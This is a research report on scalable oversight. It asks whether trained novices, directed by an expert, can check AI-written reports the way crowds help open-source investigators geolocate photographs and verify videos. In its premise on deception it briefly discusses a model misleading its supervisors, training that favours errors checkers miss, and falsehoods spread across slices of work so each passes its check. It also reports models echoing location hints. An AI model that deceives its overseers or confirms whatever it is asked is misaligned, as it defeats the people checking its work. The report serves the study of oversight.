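# Dividing hard verification among trained novices: what crowd-expert open-source investigations show about overseeing AI

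## The oversight problem and the case for dividing the work

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research concerned with how people can judge the work of AI systems when judging it without help would be unreliable or too expensive. One proposal is for a specialist to split the job into parts, have trained novices check them, and then make the final decision. Journalists and human rights investigators sometimes work this way when they verify online videos, photographs and documents, so their experience is relevant to whether people could check AI output the same way.

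Suppose a newspaper asks an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through long tasks largely on its own, to find out who shelled a hospital. By the next morning it delivers a report with 300 factual claims, based on videos, satellite images, flight records and posts in three languages. The newspaper employs two people who could judge such a report, and both are busy. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes outlets in the US, Canada, Croatia and Italy that already use AI to research, write and fact-check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that one AI-written research report may hold hundreds of claims and that a single claim can take hours to verify. At one hour each, 300 claims would take a specialist seven and a half working weeks. Hiring a second specialist may help less than expected, because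 verification can get much harder when a claim is even slightly outside the checker's field.

### Scalable oversight and how to test it

Researchers have used the term for two different problems. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The newspaper mainly faces the first problem, because its specialists could settle most of the 300 claims if they had weeks to do it.

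The quantity of AI output may also be a more pressing problem in general than its difficulty. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They know of no published work on how human overseers could keep pace, for instance when AI systems write the code and run the experiments in an AI laboratory. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks they had notes, draft papers and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can take over part of that work, but no comparable program can establish who filmed a video of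 a burning hospital.

Two broad approaches to oversight are giving the human judge an AI assistant and breaking the judge's task into smaller ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes both for checking AI summaries of a thousand people's opinions. Factored cognition, the idea that many people or models can do hard thinking while each sees only a small part of the problem, is an example of the second approach. So is the newspaper's option of passing claims to trained novices.

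Any such method is hard to test if nobody can say whether its verdicts were right. Bowman and colleagues adopted a way around this problem that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that a model already does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, for instance by questioning it, comparing its answers or retraining it, without help from the specialists or anything the specialists have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the specialists score the result against what the model does under their own supervision. The researchers then revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle. They want a method that works on the first attempt without specialist correction, since no specialist could correct a sufficiently capable system. Cotra's example was whether people with no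 clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a textbook.

The 2022 trial was a simplified version. Ten hired participants, five for each of two tests, answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant, and an answer key replaced the specialists. One test drew on exam questions in specialised subjects. The other asked about short stories of around 5,000 words and allowed five minutes, though such stories ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. This second test reasonably resembles the situation of a reviewer who doesn't have time to read all the text. The design is still used. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask an AI for software in everyday language and lack the expertise to review the code.

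### Open-source investigation and its crowds

An open-source investigation, or OSINT (from "open-source intelligence"), relies on publicly available material. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a standard that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, defines open-source information as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes satellite images for sale and posts on sites that anyone may join, but not information that an investigator gets by messaging a witness. Journalists, police officers and human rights workers use these methods to document war crimes, find missing people and debunk false reports. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes investigators who have recently used them to examine bot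 networks and generative AI systems.

*OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024), a study of trained students who worked for professional investigators, divides the process into four stages. For footage of the shelled hospital, the stages would go roughly as follows.

- *Discover.* Investigators search social media by place, date and keyword for posts that show the attack.
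- *Verify.* They establish whether the footage is original or recycled from an earlier event, who posted it, when someone filmed it and where.
- *Archive.* They save a copy with a record of its origin, because posts disappear.
- *Report.* They set out the findings and the evidence for them.

The order of the steps can vary. The *Berkeley Protocol* puts preservation before verification, which makes sense if a post might disappear before anyone finishes checking it.

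Most of an investigator's time goes on discovery and verification, and the volume of material keeps growing. Dean Baquet, then executive editor of the *New York Times*, responded to the newspaper's early investigations by asking, "How do we scale this?" (Reuters Institute, *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*). One answer is to bring in more people, but how they are involved matters. In a traditional police inquiry, the public sends in tips and the police do everything else. On internet forums, amateurs have run whole investigations without professionals, and they are best known for failures such as naming the wrong people after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. *CrowdSolve* (Venkatagiri, Gautam and Luther, 2021) describes an arrangement between these two, the *expert-led crowdsourced investigation*, in which experts supply the material, direct the crowd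 to particular topics, and alone draw the final conclusions. At the event it describes, more than 250 amateurs worked on two unsolved murders, analysing the case files they were given and collecting no evidence of their own.

In expert-led crowdsourcing, a specialist chooses the questions, corrects the novices and decides the outcome, whereas specialists in a sandwiching experiment take part only in the scoring. Success in expert-led crowdsourcing therefore shows that a crowd can help scarce experts cover more material, but it is weaker evidence that a crowd can replace expertise that nobody has. This makes it a better analogy for overseeing AI work that is too long for the available experts to check than for work that is too difficult for them.

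### Microtasks and macrotasks

An expert with a crowd still has to decide how large a task to give each person. A *microtask* takes minutes, needs little training and has a simple answer, such as whether the shop sign in a video frame matches the one in a photograph. A *macrotask*, such as finding where a video first appeared, is larger and needs trained skill, some context and a choice of method. Schmitz and Lykourentzou (2016), in *It's about time*, add that the results are judged differently. Several people can answer the same microtask and settle it by majority vote, but a macrotask produces an open-ended answer that someone has to read and assess.

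*Self-Organizing Teams in Online Work Settings* (2021) uses the word macrotask more strictly, for work that is hard to divide into a fixed sequence of steps and requires each worker to keep the whole problem in view. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mean a sizeable piece of an investigation that a trained person can carry out alongside others, which is the more useful sense for checking an AI report. They prefer macrotasks to microtasks because microtasks tend to remove the context that an investigation depends on, and because they leave the expert no chance to step in halfway. The result then depends on how well someone designed the questions at the start and combined the answers at the end. Macrotasks do, however, require trained workers and give the expert longer answers to read.

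### The argument in six premises

In this report, a *slice* is one part of the divided job, a *checker* is the non-expert who judges it, and the *supervising expert* divides the job, guides the checkers and makes the final judgement. The case for checking AI output this way rests on six premises.

1. A supervising expert can cut the job into slices that trained novices can judge.
2. Each slice carries the context its verdict needs.
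3. The verdicts combine into a reliable verdict on the whole.
4. The expert's time grows more slowly than the amount of work under check.
5. Nobody has made or chosen the material to defeat the checks.
6. Human checkers add something that AI checkers lack.

If all six premises hold, the newspaper's two specialists and a few dozen trained novices could responsibly pass or reject reports that the specialists could not get through alone. If any of the first five fails, the verdicts may be wrong or the specialists may not save any work. If only premise 6 fails, dividing the work may still be sound, but the newspaper might as well give the slices to machines.

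The first premise is that an expert can divide the work into pieces that trained novices can check. But investigations do not divide neatly into independent pieces. *Dropping the Baton* (Li, 2019) describes making sense of evidence as a loop of interdependent steps, in which the answer to one question may determine the next question. A finished AI report is easier to divide than a live investigation because its claims are already written down. Novices may still be unable to check some of those claims, since training in general methods, such as tracing an image to its source, may do little to help them judge a claim about the blast pattern of a particular shell. The premise would be doubtful if trained checkers often misjudged pieces that specialists settle quickly, or if the expert had to work through most of the report before dividing it sensibly.

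The second premise concerns context. No one can check "The convoy arrived two days later" without knowing which convoy it was and what it arrived two days after. Huang and colleagues therefore define their checking task so that every claim comes with the full report in which it appears. This supplies the context, but it undoes much of the division of work because each checker now has a long document to read. The supervising expert has to find a slice of the report that is short enough to check quickly but long enough to understand, and for some claims no such slice may exist. A good test would be to have people judge the same claims with and without the surrounding material. If their verdicts are markedly better with it, the slices were too thin.

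**Premise 3: combination.** Somebody has to choose a *combination rule*, which turns many verdicts into one. Huang and colleagues use a strict rule within each sentence, so if any part is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence takes that label. Strict rules reduce *misses* (real problems that checkers let pass) but increase *false alarms* (sound items that checkers flag). Checkers who wrongly flag one sound claim in twenty would raise 15 false alarms over 300 sound claims. Lenient rules reduce false alarms but increase misses. Neither kind of rule helps when every claim in a report is true but the conclusion is wrong, for example because the agent left out the footage that points to the other army. Evidence that serious faults often don't show up in any single slice would count heavily against the premise, more than a high error rate on single slices, which extra checkers can sometimes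 reduce.

**Premise 4** is that the expert's hours grow more slowly than the number of claims. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, traces the idea of supervision as a costly resource with a budget to the scalable oversight literature, and proposes reporting the burden of oversight next to an agent's reliability. Dividing the work creates jobs that a lone expert would not have. Someone must write the slices of work, train the novices, answer their questions, settle their disagreements and recheck whatever they flag. Training is mostly done once and can serve many reports, but the other work tends to grow with the number of claims. If an expert needs an hour to check a claim, and fifty minutes to brief a novice and review the answer, the crowd saves ten minutes of the expert's time but adds the novice's wages. Expert hours that rise in step with the number of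 claims would refute the premise, and a trial that leaves out preparation hours provides very little evidence about it.

**Premise 5: deception.** Open-source investigators have never been able to assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. The *Berkeley Protocol* warns that people who post material online can now manipulate it with relative ease, and Malachy Browne, who helped found the *New York Times* visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute that visual and audio verification will become "extremely challenging". Bowman and colleagues want AI oversight that works even when premise 5 is false because a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. A model can also mislead them without intending to. If developers train it on the checkers' verdicts, training favours whatever passes, including errors that the checkers reliably overlook. *Adversarial input* is material that someone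 or something has made or selected to pass the checks although it is false or harmful. The premise looks weak if a party who knows how the expert divides the work can spread a falsehood across the slices so that each one looks sound.

**Premise 6 is that people add correct verdicts to those of AI checkers.** AI systems can also check claims, and they work faster and at any hour. According to Bodkin and colleagues, one OpenAI researcher wrote that staff there have little choice but to have one copy of a model read another's output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a dilemma in which an AI judge brings back the risk of fluent falsehoods that the review was meant to contain, while human judges use up scarce review capacity. Novices could ease that scarcity if they catch errors that AI checkers share with the system under review. Another reason to keep people involved is that Article 14 of the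 EU AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. This requirement doesn't ensure that they catch errors, and *READY or Not* warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking. The fair test is to compare AI checkers alone with AI checkers plus people, at equal cost. Premise 6 fails if the people add no correct verdicts or merely repeat what the AI told them, even if they are diligent.

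## Geolocating photographs with paid crowd workers

Geolocation means finding exactly where someone took a photograph or video. In the newspaper's report on the shelled hospital, it would settle whether a video of the attack was filmed in that town. It is a good test of premise 1 (slices that novices can judge) and premise 2 (enough context in each slice) because its slowest part divides into hundreds of near-identical microtasks, and researchers who already know where the camera was can score every answer.

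### How experts find a place and why novices struggle

An expert starts with clues that narrow down the location, such as road signs, shop names, phone numbers, logos, building styles or plants. Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2019), in *GroundTruth*, give the invented example of a photograph that supposedly shows a violent protest in a German city. The signs and buildings look Austrian, and a reverse image search of a logo on one building leads to a business with offices in three Austrian cities. The expert then has to search all three without any more clues.

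The expert then draws an *aerial diagram*, a sketch of how the scene would look from directly above, and scans satellite images for a place that matches it. This can take hours or days and may still fail.

Beginners find it hard to match a street-level photograph to a satellite image. The photograph shows the fronts of buildings, hides whatever stands behind them and makes a nearby wall look larger than a distant tower. The satellite image shows roofs, road layouts and the gaps between buildings. Anyone comparing the two has to imagine the scene from above, guess at distances and work out which way the camera pointed. Kohler, Purviance and Luther (2017), in *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing*, quote an expert who warned that distorted perspective easily misleads novices. They tested whether novices could search satellite images if somebody else first drew a diagram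 of the scene from above.

### Two experiments with 540 workers each

Kohler and colleagues hired their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker saw a satellite map of a district in Brasília, Charlotte or Los Angeles, divided into a four-by-four grid. The worker compared the 16 squares one at a time with a reference picture and clicked "Yes / Maybe" or "No" for each. One square was always the correct location, but the workers didn't know that. They got a short tutorial, had ten minutes for the task, and earned $1.21.

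The researchers chose the number of squares based on pilot studies. Workers who saw only one square tended to do poorly, which the researchers put down to a lack of context, and they did worse still when a distinctive feature lay in a corner or ran off the edge. Kohler and colleagues give no figures for this, so the size of the effect is unknown. Workers probably need to see the neighbourhood to know what is distinctive in it. A wide junction, for example, is a better clue in a district with one of them than in a district with ten. This matters for premise 2 because the smallest possible slice was too small even in a task as simple as matching two pictures. Showing each worker more squares took fairly little time, since workers in the pilots needed about five minutes on average to judge all 16.

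Individual workers varied a lot, so the researchers sorted them into groups of three and applied a *one-yes rule*, which keeps a square in the search if at least one of the three says yes or maybe. Majority voting had produced worse results in the pilots. The one-yes rule suits a search for a single target because discarding the right square ruins the search, while keeping a wrong one only gives the expert another square to check. In the first experiment, the right square stayed in the search because of a single worker's yes between 5% and 75% of the time, depending on the place and the diagram. A majority vote would have discarded it in all of those cases. Because the rule is vulnerable to lazy workers, the researchers replaced anyone who said yes to all 16 squares.

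The first experiment varied the diagram's level of detail. Groups found the target 98.3% of the time with a medium-detail diagram, which showed roads, road markings and the outlines of buildings. They found it 91.7% of the time with roads alone or with vegetation and parking added. The medium diagram also produced the fewest false alarms (42.3% of the wrong squares), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

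The second experiment compared the medium diagram with the original photograph. Each row below covers 60 groups of three.

| What the workers saw | Groups that flagged the right square | Wrong squares flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 98.3% | 51.3% |
| Diagram and photograph | 90% | 48% |
| Photograph only | 78.3% | 47% |

With the diagram, 59 of the 60 groups kept the target in the search, compared with 47 with the photograph, a significant difference. The diagram also led to slightly more false alarms, but that increase was not significant. In every condition, the crowd ruled out about half the area. Workers who had both pictures did no better than those who had only the diagram, and they spent 72% of their time on the photograph. A slice therefore needs the right context in a form the checker can use, and adding the original material may distract from that context.

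The 98.3% is a best case. A member of the research team drew the diagrams while looking at satellite images of the correct places, then trimmed them for the second experiment to what the photographs showed. An investigator who is still searching can't draw diagrams this way, because they don't yet know the correct place. All three places were also urban and of moderate difficulty, and 16 squares is a small search.

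### GroundTruth and its eleven experts

GroundTruth is an online system in which a working investigator makes the drawing. Venkatagiri and colleagues tested it with 11 experts and 567 crowd workers. The experts came from newsrooms, a police department, a bank, a military and several private firms, and all had verified or geolocated images weekly for at least a year. Each expert chose one of 24 Street View scenes without landmarks. To save time, the researchers supplied a search area 240 to 300 times as large as the area in the photograph.

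1. The expert spends up to ten minutes drawing an aerial diagram and estimates its width in metres.
2. The expert marks a search area on a satellite map, and the software divides it into cells as wide as the diagram.
3. Three workers compare each cell with the diagram. They judge blocks of 16 cells, as in the earlier experiments, and never see the photograph.
4. The verdicts appear on the expert's map as a heatmap. A cell turns red if nobody said yes, and otherwise orange, light green or dark green for one, two or three yeses.
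5. The expert searches the same map while the colours come in, can hide them at any time, and has 30 minutes to choose a cell.

Investigators can also use the diagram to control how much the crowd learns. A military analyst who took part pointed out that a photograph from a war zone may contain things an investigator doesn't want to show strangers, whereas the diagram gave the workers almost no information about the case.

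The table below gives the result of every session, with times counted from the moment the expert had marked the search area.

| Place | Area the crowd ruled out | Crowd flagged the right cell | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque | 66.5% | after 11 min | one cell away, 23 min |
| Fort McPherson, Canada | 40.8% | after 14 min | right cell, 6 min |
| Bangkok | 40.6% | after 5 min | seven cells away, 29 min |
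| Stockholm | 42.9% | after 22 min | right cell, 2 min |
| Honolulu | 27.3% | never | right cell, 10 min |
| Simav, Turkey | 39.9% | after 5 min | two cells away, 14 min |
| Cape Town | 53.9% | never | right cell, 3 min |
| Dubai | 30.1% | after 7 min | right cell, 27 min |
| Southampton | 41.8% | after 17 min | right cell, 6 min |
| Majorca | 47.1% | never | two cells away, 25 min |
| Jambi, Indonesia (area did not contain the place) | 41.7% | not possible | wrongly "found" it, 6 min |

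In the ten ordinary sessions, six experts chose exactly the right cell. The crowds kept the right cell in the search in seven sessions and ruled out 43% of the area on average. Majorca was the only session in which both the expert and the crowd missed. Venkatagiri and colleagues conclude from these results that crowds can help real experts, and suggest that the experts might have done better if they had paid closer attention to the crowd.

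The times in the table support a more cautious reading. In four of the six successful sessions, the expert found the cell before the crowd had judged it. In the other two, the crowd had already flagged the cell in Dubai but ruled it out in Honolulu. The crowd may have helped in other ways. The journalist who searched Fort McPherson said it was best at blocking out areas without the right features. But the researchers had no time to test the same experts without a crowd, so we don't know how much time it saved them, if any.

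Seven out of ten is also not far above chance. The crowds left 57% of the cells in the search, so workers who flagged that many at random would have kept the right one in five or six sessions. Unanimous yes votes were sometimes more informative. In Fort McPherson, all three workers said yes to only about three of the 192 cells, and one of those was correct. In Dubai, all three said yes to about 22 of the 144 cells, including the right one.

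The diagrams probably caused much of the fall from 98.3%. The one for Honolulu included features that appeared in neither the photograph nor the satellite image, and no worker picked the right cell. The expert on the Majorca photograph asked workers to look for white shutters and a large green lamp, which would be hard to make out from above. For the Dubai photograph, a police investigator marked two rectangles as high-rise buildings in a district full of high-rises. He blamed his drawing for the false alarms and said he would normally have spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. All eleven experts said they would have drawn their diagrams differently and taken longer. Two also wanted to add written notes, for instance that the scene looked like the outskirts of a city.

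### The search with no answer

In the Jambi session, the researchers deliberately gave the expert an area that did not contain the photographed place. After six minutes he said he had found it, though he also said it would be hard to confirm the location directly without recent, high-quality satellite images.

The crowd's results did little to show the expert that he had the wrong district. Workers ruled out 42% of the area, about as much as in the other sessions, and all three said yes to about eight of the 144 cells. A heatmap of the wrong district therefore looked much like a heatmap of the right one. This follows from the design, because workers compare each cell with the diagram and nobody asks them whether the place is on the map. The expert also chose before the workers had finished.

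One session is too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers had also told their experts that the answer was in the search area, which could encourage a false match. Real investigators often start with a similar belief, though, because whoever posted the video has named a city. People checking an AI report are in the same position when they are given a location to confirm. It would be sensible to include some searches where the location isn't in the area, and to count how often the expert and the crowd report a match anyway.

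### Conditions that made the division possible

Premise 1 held in the controlled experiments because somebody did the hardest part, drawing the street view as an aerial diagram, before dividing the work. Novices could not reliably make that conversion, but they could compare two aerial views. One diagram served between 144 and 288 cells in GroundTruth, so even an hour spent drawing it would come to less than half a minute per cell. The 300 claims in the newspaper's report involve different questions, and if each needs its own translation into something a novice can judge, the expert has to do 300 translations. The method fits better where an AI report makes many claims of the same type, for instance that forty aircraft left certain airports on certain days, because one set of instructions would cover all forty.

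The arrangement also relies on the expert being able to confirm a correct match with little effort. An expert who is shown the right cell can compare its roofs and roads with the photograph without repeating the search. This is usually easier than finding the cell, but GroundTruth reports a case where it failed. The expert on the Bangkok photograph opened the correct cell, which the crowd had marked dark green, and thought it a possible match. He then excluded it because some features looked different from the satellite's angle, and chose another dark green cell 700 metres away. Many claims in an AI report are harder to confirm than a location. If a novice flags the sentence "No other army had artillery within range", the specialist may need as long to check it as they would have without the flag.

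Finally, false alarms do little harm in this kind of search. A crowd that wrongly flags half the squares is still useful if an expert can dismiss most of them at a glance, and the expert can stop once the right one turns up. The expert can also start with the squares that got the most yes votes. In Kohler and colleagues' second experiment, that ranking put the target in the top group 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But a similar rate of false alarms on 300 sound claims would leave the newspaper's specialists with 150 to recheck, which would take almost four working weeks at an hour each. They also couldn't stop at the first real error, because the report may contain more.

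### AI models and the remaining need for a crowd

When Kohler and colleagues ran their experiments, software was a poor substitute for people. They cite a test in which the neural network PlaNet beat expert players in 28 of 50 rounds of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing where Street View images were taken. The median errors of the network and the players were between 1,100 and 2,300 km, too large to identify a street.

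General-purpose language models changed this in 2025. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, ran 500 tests that June, and that ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did best, ahead of the image search tool Google Lens. Models could still be badly wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that the chatbot Grok identified a photograph of floods in Spain as Venice, and that models that got the location wrong often then got the date and the photographer wrong too.

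The models of 2026 are much better. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to locate 6,000 geotagged Flickr photographs without tools. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km. Top GeoGuessr players have a median of 151 km, and Anthropic concluded that its models were approaching superhuman ability. The comparison is loose because the players worked on different images, although they had the advantage of moving around the scene. Claude Mythos Preview placed only 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km, which is the more relevant figure for an investigator.

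In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, a Bellingcat study, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested Anthropic's claim on 52 photographs that had never appeared online. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 km of the true location, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. In some conditions the models narrowed down the location faster than a person could, but none came close to reliably finding the exact spot. Postma and Ramalho conclude that people are still necessary, particularly where a mistake could lead to deaths.

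The most striking result comes from a very small test in *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). They used ten private photographs from ten countries. The free version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km and placed six of the ten within 1 km. The fact-checkers ran the test only once and warn that chance may have affected the results. They also ranked the photographs by difficulty beforehand, but their ranking didn't always match the models' results. The photograph they considered easiest, taken beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, came seventh of ten in the combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. So an expert can't assume that a model will be right about easy pictures and wrong about hard ones.

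How models compare with human experts depends heavily on the rules. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models move around in Street View without internet access. On 42 rounds from the game's world championship finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 km. The players had a map but only one minute, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. *GeoGuesser Bench* did not include GPT-6, and ChatGPT could search the web in the Chinese test, which probably explains part of the gap between the two results.

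A paid crowd is still useful mainly when the model is a few kilometres off and the expert is short of time. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, which is within the range that GroundTruth's experts searched alone in less than half an hour. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres. Searching that area in cells 100 metres wide would cost up to about $74,000 at GroundTruth's rates of up to $2 per worker and three workers for every block of 16 cells.

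Software is also taking over that part of the search. The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 describe Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool that compares a photograph with satellite and street images, ranks the candidates and passes only the best few to a language model. The division of labour is much like GroundTruth's, with image-matching programs in place of the crowd. Geo-Sleuth's median error on the ten photographs was 0.63 km. Cox (2026) reports in *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* that a specialised tool named Raven can now find which house a photograph was taken in.

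For most photographs, then, an investigator no longer needs a crowd to suggest where to look, but somebody still has to confirm the answer. Models have a weakness here that resembles what happened in the Jambi session. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a location hint with each picture and lists falsely confirming location claims as one of two ways they fail. Even with the hint, the best two models came within 1 km only about half the time. Models simply echoed the hint between 12% and 42% of the time. An investigator who asks "Is this the hospital in that town?" may therefore get a yes based more on the question than on the picture.

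Explanations could make a model's answer easier to check. *GeoRC* (2026) compared the reasons models gave for where a photograph was taken with those of champion GeoGuessr players, who can point to specific road furniture, plants or buildings. The best model it tested, GPT-4.1, did worse than the players, though that model is now old. A supervising expert can divide a list of visible clues among novices, with one checking the shape of a bridge and another the lettering on a sign.

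These tests scored models against true coordinates or expert players, so they don't show whether novices can catch a model's mistakes. Researchers could take the locations a model proposes for a set of photographs, make some of the locations wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones groups of workers reject. They could also test premise 6, that people add something, by giving a second AI model the same task.

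## Trained novices working for professional investigators

Matching a diagram to a satellite image is only one of the jobs involved in verifying a video. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried giving trained students all of them in OSINT Research Studios, a university course taught in the autumn of 2021. The course resembles the newspaper's plan more closely than GroundTruth does, because a professional hands out several kinds of question and has to read the answers.

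### Why the designers rejected microtasks

Researchers had already used microtasks for whole investigations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite systems that split fictional murder mysteries and terrorist plots into pieces for a crowd to solve. But a fictional mystery comes with a fixed set of documents. On the open internet, a hashtag may lead to an account, and the account to a group on another platform. It would be very hard to write those steps beforehand as yes-or-no questions.

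The designers therefore treated discovery and verification as *complex problem-solving tasks*, which people can approach in several ways but can't complete without the relevant skills. In *CoSINT*, Venkatagiri, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research which found that rigid crowd workflows constrain complex and creative work. They had 46 students investigate online misinformation in competing teams that also shared their findings. The students chose what to collect, which tools to use and how to structure their reports.

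Another reason was that investigation tools often stop working when a social media platform changes. A crowd that knows only one tool then becomes useless, but people who understand how to trace a source can switch to another tool. That understanding takes training, and there was some evidence that training helps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on complex web searches in which every form of training beat no training and studying experts' examples improved accuracy most.

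They settled on five macrotasks.

| Macrotask | What the student does | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds posts, hashtags and accounts connected with a topic, place or date | Advanced searches, following links between accounts |
| Source analysis | Traces where material first appeared and who is behind the account | Reverse image search, checks for automated accounts |
| Fact-checking | Tests a written claim | Earlier fact-checks, official documents |
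| Image analysis | Looks for visual clues and signs of editing | Metadata, shadows, the weather on the day |
| Geolocation | Finds where someone took a picture | Satellite images, Street View |

The five professionals who later worked with the students rated how useful each macrotask was to their own investigations, from 1 to 3. All five gave geolocation a 3. The four verification tasks together averaged 2.85, and discovery averaged 2.4. Two of the professionals found discovery less useful because it can give an investigator too much material that nobody can verify.

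Of the five tasks, only discovery could turn up footage that the AI agent left out of its report. The four verification tasks seem the natural ones to give novices, since a finished report already contains the claims to check, but an expert who skips discovery because it is messy would be checking only what the agent included.

### Half a semester of training

The crowd consisted of 30 computer science students in their third or fourth year at two US universities. They spent the first two weeks learning about open-source investigation, including well-known cases and the practice of documenting every step so that others can repeat it. Each of the following weeks covered one macrotask. The instructor demonstrated the methods, and the students then practised in teams, each aiming for at least three good submissions.

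The training also covered conduct. Students could look at public material but not contact the people they were investigating, hack anything or trick anyone into handing over private information. They worked through virtual machines and accounts that didn't reveal who they were, and they had to save a copy of every post they submitted.

In the second half of the semester, the novices worked for professional investigators. Before each session, the researchers helped the investigator choose a topic and break it into macrotasks, either in a half-hour meeting or by email. Each session lasted 75 minutes.

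1. The expert, usually on a video call, explained what they wanted to know.
2. The expert and the researchers gave each of the eight teams, of three or four students, its own part of the job. Teams might get different countries, platforms or questions.
3. The teams took five minutes to decide who would do what.
4. They investigated for about an hour and sent in findings through an online form. The answers appeared in a shared spreadsheet, where the expert read and commented on them while the work continued.
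5. The expert told the students what had been useful.

Students mostly worked individually within their teams, each on a different platform, and talked when they got stuck. The designers originally gave every team a leader but dropped the role when students said it didn't help. Giving the teams separate territories did prevent wasted work. The first session produced two duplicates among 38 submissions, and later sessions produced none.

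### A video of Anthony Fauci in five questions

In the first session, a fact-checker with more than five years' experience brought a viral Instagram clip of Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known specialist in infectious diseases. In the clip, Fauci talks about introducing an infectious agent into a population, which made it seem that he was responsible for the HIV/AIDS epidemic. The fact-checker divided the problem into five questions.

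1. Is the video genuine, or did someone doctor it?
2. Where, when and why was Fauci speaking?
3. What was he talking about when he made the remark, and what else did he mention about the epidemic?
4. What is the background of the Instagram user?
5. Has anyone already published an article or fact-check about the clip or the remark, and where else has the clip appeared?

The first question calls for image analysis, the fourth for source analysis and the fifth for fact-checking. The second and third are harder to separate, because a student who finds a full recording of the event can probably answer both, along with most of the first. Because the questions overlap, a team that works strictly on its own question might search for an hour for something another team has already found.

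The third question matters most because an unedited clip can still mislead if it leaves out the sentences that explain the remark. A team with only the first question could correctly report that such a clip was genuine. The third question was on the list because an experienced fact-checker knew how such clips deceive people. A supervising expert who divides up an AI report needs similar foresight, although the same five questions, slightly adapted, would suit any quotation in it.

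The fact-checker called the answers for the most part "very strong" and was pleased with how fast they came. But one student said that the fact-checker kept remarking that the submissions matched what he had already found, which left the student feeling that he hadn't contributed. The fact-checker also said that he would do his own research in advance if he ran the session again, and that he would still feel the need to do the fact-checking himself even with a crowd's help. That is reasonable for someone whose name goes on the result, but it means the crowd saved him little work on the central question. He saw more promise in giving students side tasks, such as researching the background of whoever posted a clip, while he worked on the main claim.

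### What the five sessions produced

| Expert | What the students looked for | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | Origin and meaning of the Fauci clip | 38 |
| Law enforcement officer | Pictures and videos of a mountain range on certain dates | 29 |
| Human rights investigator | A leader's whereabouts in Ukraine before their death; evidence of immigrants used as political pawns | 58, together with the local journalist's session |
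| Investigative journalist | Anti-vaccine protests across Europe | 71 |
| Local news journalist | A politician's public appearances; the debate over deer hunting within city limits | See above |

Students made 196 submissions, a little over one per student per hour. Experts wrote feedback on 112 of them, usually a sentence or two. The lack of feedback on the other 84 is hard to interpret. The law enforcement officer said he gave no feedback when a submission held nothing relevant, but an expert short of time might also have skipped a good one.

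The officer used his session to look for traces of a homicide suspect but didn't tell the students who the suspect was. He asked them for social media posts from one mountain range, within certain dates, that showed people or vehicles. This kept the case confidential, much as GroundTruth's diagrams hid the photograph, and ensured that no student could accuse the wrong person. The students sent in 29 items, while an open appeal to the public for the same kind of material had brought in 15. The officer thought the hour's work would have taken one person at least a full day.

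If he was right, the session saved him most of a working day, since it took under two hours of his time including preparation. It also took about 30 hours of student time, after half a semester of training that somebody else provided. The comparison of 29 with 15 covers only quantity, and we don't know how many of the 29 items helped the case. The students had training, precise instructions and an hour set aside for the job, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these.

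The study had no baseline, because nobody gave the same tasks to untrained people or to an expert working alone. Nor did anyone measure accuracy by scoring the submissions against known answers. The favourable verdicts are the experts' impressions, given in interviews after their sessions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used design-based research, in which researchers repeatedly revise a design while people use it, and they acknowledge that they set no tests of the crowd's performance.

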